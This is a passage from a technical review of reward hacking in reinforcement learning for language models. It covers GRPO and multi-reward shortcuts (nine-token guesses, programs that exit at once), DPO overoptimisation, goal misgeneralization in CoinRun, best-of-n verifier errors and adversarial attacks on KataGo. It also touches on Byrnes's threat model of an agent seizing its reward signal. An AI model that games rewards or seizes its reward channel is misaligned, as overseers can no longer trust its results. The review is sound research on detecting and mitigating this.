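Reward hacking is well documented under GRPO. Most of the collapses described earlier, with process reward models and with model judges, happened under GRPO or a close relative. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run with eight responses per prompt, in which a 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems with a loophole it could exploit. The measured reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps. The true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two.

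Their remedy changes the update but keeps the same reward. They first train briefly on clean data, find the main directions in which the parameters move, and then restrict reinforcement learning to those directions. With this restriction, the true reward was still between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes. How the algorithm computes its updates can therefore greatly affect hacking, although this method needs clean data and an ordinary change of baseline does not.

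Developers often add a second reward to the first, such as a bonus for short answers on top of a reward for correct ones. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, show that the sum can favour the easier reward even when both are reasonable. In their model, the policy chooses between a shortcut, which always earns the bonus, and real work, which usually earns the correctness reward. Suppose the shortcut is correct 10% of the time, while real work is correct 91% of the time and earns the bonus 10% of the time. The average of the two rewards is

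$$\text{shortcut: } \frac{0.10 + 1}{2} = 0.55, \qquad \text{real work: } \frac{0.91 + 0.10}{2} = 0.505.$$

They prove that GRPO's average dynamics then lead to the shortcut from any starting point. In their simulation, Dr. GRPO and the exact policy gradient also end at the shortcut. PPO with a perfect critic would follow the exact gradient, so a critic would not help in this model.

The experiments with language models had similar results. In mathematics, the second reward went to answers under 200 tokens in one experiment and to negative answers in another. In programming, it went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds in one experiment and in under 3 milliseconds in another. No correct program ran in under 3 milliseconds. The table gives the percentage of problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved in at least one of four attempts.

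| Reward and method | Short answer | Negative answer | Fast program | Instant exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6 | 7.6 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| Correctness only, GRPO | 63.4 | 63.4 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| Both rewards, GRPO | 22.0 | 4.1 | 35.0 | 10.8 |
| Both rewards, Dr. GRPO | 21.2 | 3.9 | 39.1 | 7.5 |
| Both rewards, MO-GRPO | 21.7 | 2.1 | 37.2 | 12.3 |
| Second reward only if correct, GRPO | 58.1 | 63.2 | 59.5 | 58.5 |

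With the bonus for short answers, all three methods that added the rewards ended with responses of nine tokens, just enough to state a guess. Neither dropping the standard deviation nor using MO-GRPO, which divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, made much difference. *MO-GRPO* (2025) introduced this method because ordinary GRPO can optimise one objective at the expense of the others, and reports better results in translation and instruction following. But giving rewards equal influence does not prevent exploitation when one reward is much easier to earn.

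The last row of the table uses ordinary GRPO and changes only the reward, so that the second goal counts only when the answer is correct. This change prevented nearly all of the damage, and the mathematics answers were still 44% shorter than with a reward for correctness alone. In these experiments, whether the policy hacked depended on the choice of reward and hardly at all on the choice among the three estimators.

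Dividing by the standard deviation could matter more when the second reward has a small weight. If no response in a group is correct, the rewards take only two values, 0 and the weight, so after the division a weight of 0.1 has the same effect as a weight of 1. In runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and the negative-answer bonus, lowering the weight to 0.1 delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. With the larger model, the lower weight prevented collapse under the negative-answer bonus but not under the short-answer bonus. Li and colleagues tested the weighted sum only with GRPO. A run with Dr. GRPO and the same weights would show how much of the failure comes from the division.

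### Do critic-free methods resist hacking?

Surveys sometimes claim that training without a critic reduces reward hacking. *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) states, without giving evidence, that GRPO "addresses reward hacking". *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) states, also without data, that GRPO reduces the errors that imperfect preference models cause, and adds that reward models for images are especially easy to hack. The claim may come from confusing a critic's errors with a reward model's errors. GRPO removes the critic's errors, but nothing in its formula corrects the reward model.

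Hu and colleagues argue instead that normalising within each group encourages reward hacking. In their runs with a shared reward model, GRPO's reward and KL divergence both rose quickly, while REINFORCE++ gained reward with much less divergence. They interpret this as a sign of hacking, but a policy can change a lot without getting worse, and the two policies scored almost the same on a separate chat benchmark (46.8 for GRPO and 46.7 for REINFORCE++). The runs also differed in how they applied the KL penalty and in group size, with four responses per prompt for GRPO and one for REINFORCE++.

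Their second test used only 30 competition problems for training and 30 from the following year for evaluation. On the first attempt, GRPO solved 95% of the training problems and none of the new ones, while REINFORCE++ solved 71% and 2.5%. With 16 attempts per problem, the reported scores on the new problems were 0.4% for GRPO and 40% for REINFORCE++, although the GRPO figure is hard to interpret, since a single solved problem out of 30 would be 3.3%. The result suggests that GRPO memorised the answers. Memorising raises the reward without improving the intended skill, but it results from having too few problems rather than from a grading error.

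Hu and colleagues cite ScaleRL, whose larger tests used about 16,000 GPU-hours and found normalising by batch only slightly better than normalising by group. The evidence against dividing by each group's standard deviation is therefore strongest for noisy continuous rewards and for small bonuses on tasks the policy rarely completes. It is weak evidence about critics, because Dr. GRPO avoids the division without using a critic.

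### Overoptimisation with no critic and no reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) goes further than GRPO and removes the separate reward model too. It starts from the policy that would be best for a reward $R$ with a KL penalty of strength $\tau$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\tau}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{constant}.$$

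Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy, and the constant depends only on the prompt. Human comparisons depend on the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. DPO can then train the policy directly to make the raters' choices probable, by maximising the average of

$$\log \sigma\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(y^+)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}{\pi(y^-)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}\right),$$

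where $y^+$ is the response the rater preferred and $y^-$ the one the rater rejected. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains, this has the same best policy in theory as training a reward model and then optimising it with a KL penalty.

The policy's own probabilities still represent a reward, so mistakes in the raters' choices go directly into the policy. The objective also does little to constrain responses that no rater compared. Suppose both responses in a pair start with a probability of 2%. If training lowers the preferred one to 1% and the rejected one to 0.1%, the objective improves even though the preferred response has become less likely. The 2.9 percentage points they lost have gone to responses outside the comparison, which may be good or bad.

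*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. All three methods overoptimised, with consistent trends across different amounts of KL divergence. The models are small and old by current standards, but the result shows that overoptimisation can happen without a critic or a separate reward model.

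### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would hold the starting policy, prompts, reward, KL penalty, loss formula and number of responses fixed, and change one part of the advantage at a time. Four versions would be enough:

| Version | Baseline | Lambda | Divides by the standard deviation of |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Learned critic | 1 | The batch |
| B | Learned critic | Below 1 | The batch |
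| C | Group average | – | The batch |
| D | Group average | – | Each group |

Comparing A with C would isolate the source of the baseline, comparing A with B would isolate bootstrapping, and comparing C with D would isolate the division by each group's standard deviation. According to the theory, A and C should exploit the same errors, apart from the effects of noise and clipping. B should differ if its critic overrates some kinds of text more than others. D should be worst when the reward is continuous and its errors are small but consistent.

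Researchers should add known errors to a correct reward so that they can measure the true reward exactly. One version could add a small continuous bonus for a certain style, and another could make a pass/fail checker accept a certain phrase. Researchers should also train with each estimator on the correct reward, to separate hacking from ordinary differences in learning.

Researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each version and compare the true reward at equal measured reward and at equal KL divergence, not only at equal numbers of steps. A method that learns faster will also find an exploit sooner, as the two runs by Li and colleagues illustrate.

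Testing four estimators on two flawed rewards and one correct reward, with five seeds each, would take 60 runs. Li and colleagues used 264 to 388 GPU-hours to train a 4-billion-parameter model for 300 steps, so the whole experiment would take roughly 16,000 to 23,000 GPU-hours. Wei and colleagues used about 21,000 GPU-hours on newer hardware for the language-model part of their comparison.

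## What happens to these errors after training ends?

Developers usually discard the critic after training, and its errors then persist only in the behavior the policy learned. If a critic, process reward model or verifier stays in use to guide the policy or choose among answers, its errors can lead to wrong answers on any new problem. Generating more candidate answers can make this worse.

Many language models are trained without a critic, so there is none to discard. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) finds that critic-free methods dominate current training. But developers can add a process reward model or a verifier after training, whatever method they used to train the policy.

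### Does the policy adopt the critic's goal?

PPO's policy doesn't take the critic's output as input, and that output only scales the policy's updates. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) tested whether the policy ends up with the critic's preferences anyway. They trained agents with PPO on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The reward was exactly what the researchers intended.

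When the coin was moved, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The critic made the same error. On 950 images from different stages of the game, its output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's output peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so a policy that maximized that output would have stopped there or come back. But the agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it reached it. The policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to score the wall highly, both without tracking the coin.

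Langosco and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different inductive biases, meaning the kinds of pattern each network learns most easily. The two networks also had different jobs. The critic had to predict future reward, and the end wall was a reliable sign that the coin was close. The policy had to choose moves, and going right was usually a good one. Every successful episode ended at the coin, so neither network had learned anything about what lay beyond the wall.

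This is good evidence that a PPO policy doesn't have to adopt its critic's goal, though it comes from one small game. It doesn't show that critic errors have no lasting effect, because the wall and the coin were always together in the training levels, so a critic that relied on the wall could still predict the reward accurately. When a critic's errors affect training, as in the mathematics runs where Yuan and colleagues saw responses shrink, the policy keeps the resulting behavior after the critic is gone.

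An agent can keep a habit after it stops being useful, even when no estimate was wrong. In another game, agents collected keys and earned a reward for each chest they opened. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so nearly every key was worth having. When keys instead outnumbered chests two to one, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

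More varied training can prevent such habits. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a small share of such levels may not be enough. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. A policy that fails on all of those levels loses at most 0.01 in average reward, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may produce that policy.

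One proposal is to choose training levels by regret, which is the best achievable reward on a level minus the reward the policy gets. A policy that ignores the goal has high regret on levels where the goal and the proxy favor different behavior, so training concentrates on those levels. An ideal version of this method provably limits the damage. In simple simulated worlds, existing versions were more robust than ordinary training, though they sometimes failed.

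### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

Alex Turner's broader argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) also helps explain CoinRun. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, but that this doesn't make reward the policy's aim. For example, a trainer might press a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen the robot's tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later works out that it could press the button itself, it has no obvious reason to, because training never strengthened a desire for button presses.

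Training selects for policies that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. In CoinRun, that includes reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right. Evolution likewise selected humans for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main goal.

Likewise, a policy can learn to write in a style the critic overrates without representing the critic. This is compatible with reward hacking. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the policy that learned to restate its answer dozens of times may simply have kept doing what training had reinforced. Turner's claim concerns a policy that has to choose between completing the task without reward and getting the reward without completing the task.

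A 2023 note limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Language models are also a harder case than the robot, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward that a robot starting from scratch wouldn't have. Turner has since said this makes reward-seeking more likely than it seemed in 2022.

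Turner is more worried about agents designed to search for whatever an evaluator rates highly. Suppose a mother can make her child care either about working hard or about doing things she would judge to be hard work. In the second case, the child has a reason to look for ways to fool her. An agent that searches all possible plans for the one with the highest rating has the same incentive, and a very large search will probably find a plan that the evaluator badly overrates. Comparing a few sensible plans and choosing the one that seems best is much safer, because it doesn't involve searching for the evaluator's mistakes.

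### Agents whose critic guides their plans

*The technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2022, revised 2026), part of a series on AI that would work like the human brain, describes an agent whose critic directly affects behaviour. One part of the agent proposes a plan, and a learned value function scores it. The agent normally acts on plans with high scores and discards those with low ones. PPO's critic, by contrast, evaluates actions the policy has already taken and can affect only later behaviour, through the updates.

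Byrnes divides the problem of giving such an agent the right motives into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means the reward matches what the designers want, and inner alignment means the value function correctly predicts the reward a plan will lead to. Failures of outer alignment correspond closely to reward error, and failures of inner alignment to critic error.

In a discussion of *My AGI threat model* (Byrnes, 2021), Byrnes compares the reward to an outsider who occasionally edits the agent's goals. Between edits, the agent follows its current value function, even where that function is wrong about the reward. For example, the agent needn't try to seize control of its reward signal unless its value function scores that plan highly. An error in the critic could therefore protect against this, since a perfectly accurate critic would score the plan highly because it leads to a lot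 of reward.

Byrnes's theory describes how brains and future systems might work. CoinRun can't test it because PPO's policy doesn't use the critic to choose actions. The theory is compatible with Turner's argument, which is about agents trained by policy gradients. If the CoinRun agent had used the critic's output to choose its moves, it would probably have stopped at the wall, but it would still have ignored the coin.

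### Guiding a language model with a learned score

Developers can give an ordinary language model a simple version of this design by keeping a critic after training. In value-guided decoding, the critic scores the text that each possible next token would produce, and the system adjusts the policy's probabilities accordingly:

$$\pi'(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{\hat V(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Here $\hat V(s,a)$ is the critic's prediction after adding token $a$, and a smaller $\beta$ gives the critic more influence. Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and both have a true value of 0.5. If the critic wrongly scores the second at 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the second token's probability rises from 20% to 93%. During training with $\lambda = 0.95$, the same 0.4 error, confined to a single token, would have added only 0.02 to the advantage.

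Using the critic to guide generation can still improve the output if the critic is right often enough. In *Don't Throw Away Your Value Model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) used PPO's critic to guide a search over possible continuations and reported better text than the policy produced alone.

Best-of-n sampling is simpler because it scores only complete responses, and it limits how much selection can exploit the scorer's errors. If the policy writes a response with probability $q$, that response has at most an $nq$ chance of appearing among $n$ samples. With 100 samples, a one-in-a-million response has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of being chosen. Training has no such limit because each update makes the policy more likely to sample the next exploit.

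Searching step by step weakens the protection. If the system picks the best of four candidates at each of 20 steps, it can make a particular solution up to $4^{20}$, or about a trillion, times as likely as it would be without the search. Beam search similarly extends several partial solutions at once and keeps those with the highest scores.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared these methods on mathematics problems, using a PRM trained on success rates. Beam search did better than best-of-n when the system could generate only a few solutions, but it lost this advantage as the number grew. On easy problems, more beam search could lower accuracy. Some of the selected solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. Policies trained against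 PRMs learned similar exploits, but here the search found them without changing the policy.

Beam search remained useful on harder problems. Snell and colleagues matched best-of-n with about a quarter of the computation by choosing the method according to difficulty. The models are now old, but the pattern makes sense because the policy usually gets easy problems right already. A strong search then has little to gain, and errors in the PRM can still lead it to a wrong answer.

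### Why more attempts can stop helping

A pass/fail verifier limits repeated sampling in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts a share $c$ of correct answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones. If the system stops at the first accepted answer, that answer is correct with probability

$$\frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f}.$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. If 10% of attempts are correct and the verifier accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones, then $0.1/0.145$, or 69%, of the accepted attempts are correct. More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they can't raise accuracy above 69%. A model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt will always do better than this, however many attempts the verifier checks.

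Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this problem on two similar sets of programming tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. A model's accuracy on a single attempt was strongly related to its rate of false acceptances. They conclude that no amount of resampling lets a weak model match a sufficiently strong one. When they penalized false acceptances, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

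The best number of attempts can be small because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with 60% of attempts correct, and half are hard, with 1% correct. The verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the system gives no answer if the verifier accepts nothing. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, the score is the percentage of problems answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly.

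| Attempts allowed | Correct (%) | Wrong but accepted (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5 | 3.5 | 27.0 |
| 3 | 47.1 | 8.5 | 38.6 |
| 10 | 52.2 | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| 100 | 56.8 | 43.1 | 13.7 |

Three attempts give the best score. By then the system has solved nearly all the easy problems, and most further attempts go to hard ones, where an accepted answer is wrong 83% of the time. If wrong answers were not penalized, more attempts would keep raising the score, but by less each time.

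The false acceptances can also affect later training. Stroebl and colleagues note that developers use the same procedure to collect training data, keeping only the solutions that pass. At the 69% limit, 31% of those solutions would be wrong, and the next policy would learn to imitate them.

### Choosing the highest score

With a continuous score, more samples can make the chosen answer worse even if wrong answers carry no extra penalty, as in the best-of-n experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. This depends on which kind of answer gets the highest scores. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and scores follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct answer then outscores a randomly chosen wrong one 71% of the time. But while about 64% of answers scoring above 2 are correct,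 only half of those above 3 are, and only 26% of those above 4. A larger sample tends to have a higher top score, so with enough samples the chosen answer will be wrong more often than right.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses this competition with extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. The theory predicts when accuracy keeps improving with more samples and when it starts to fall. The paper also proposes a selection method that uses much less computation than best-of-n and beats it on the datasets where accuracy falls.

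*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds the same rise and fall on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Its remedy is pessimism, or trusting a score less when the estimate behind it is uncertain. With this remedy, accuracy in this experiment kept rising as the number of samples grew. Taking the lower of two critics during training follows the same principle. Too much pessimism, however, can lead to rejecting unfamiliar answers that are better.

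Extra sampling doesn't remove solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning either. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares automatic marking with people's judgements of whole solutions and finds a gap between the two at every number of samples. These false positives were more common on harder problems, and general-purpose models produced them more often than models specialised in mathematics.

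A robot that chooses the wrong action can cause physical harm. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. In simulation with a perfect verifier, choosing among more candidate actions led to more tasks completed safely. When the researchers added controlled errors to the verifier, more candidates widened the gap between predicted and true reward, and could erase the gains and increase safety violations. Softer selection, which favours high scores without always taking the highest, helped in some conditions but didn't work for every kind of error.

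### How weak opponents beat a superhuman Go program

The Go program KataGo shows that errors in a learned evaluation can survive very successful training. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and the rules of Go determine the winner exactly, so the reward for winning has no error. After training, KataGo still uses its value estimate when it plays. One part of its neural network suggests moves, another estimates who will win, and a search uses both to choose a move.

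Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat a frozen KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat the opponent easily. It won by steering the game into unusual positions where KataGo misjudged the safety of a large group of its own stones. Human experts could learn to use the strategy without a computer's help. The strategy also worked against other strong Go programs, so a second program's evaluation might not have exposed the mistake.

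KataGo's weakness comes only partly from its estimate of who will win. Its search mostly explores moves that the network suggests, so it can miss a danger that only other moves would reveal. It can also miss a danger that lies beyond the point where it stops looking ahead and relies on the value estimate. More search made KataGo harder to beat but didn't remove the weakness.

An outside opponent found KataGo's errors, whereas in best-of-n sampling a system's own search can find errors in its scorer. The opponent had an advantage because KataGo wasn't learning from its defeats. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested several defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, including training on the positions that had fooled KataGo and using a different kind of network. Some of the defences worked against the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all of them.
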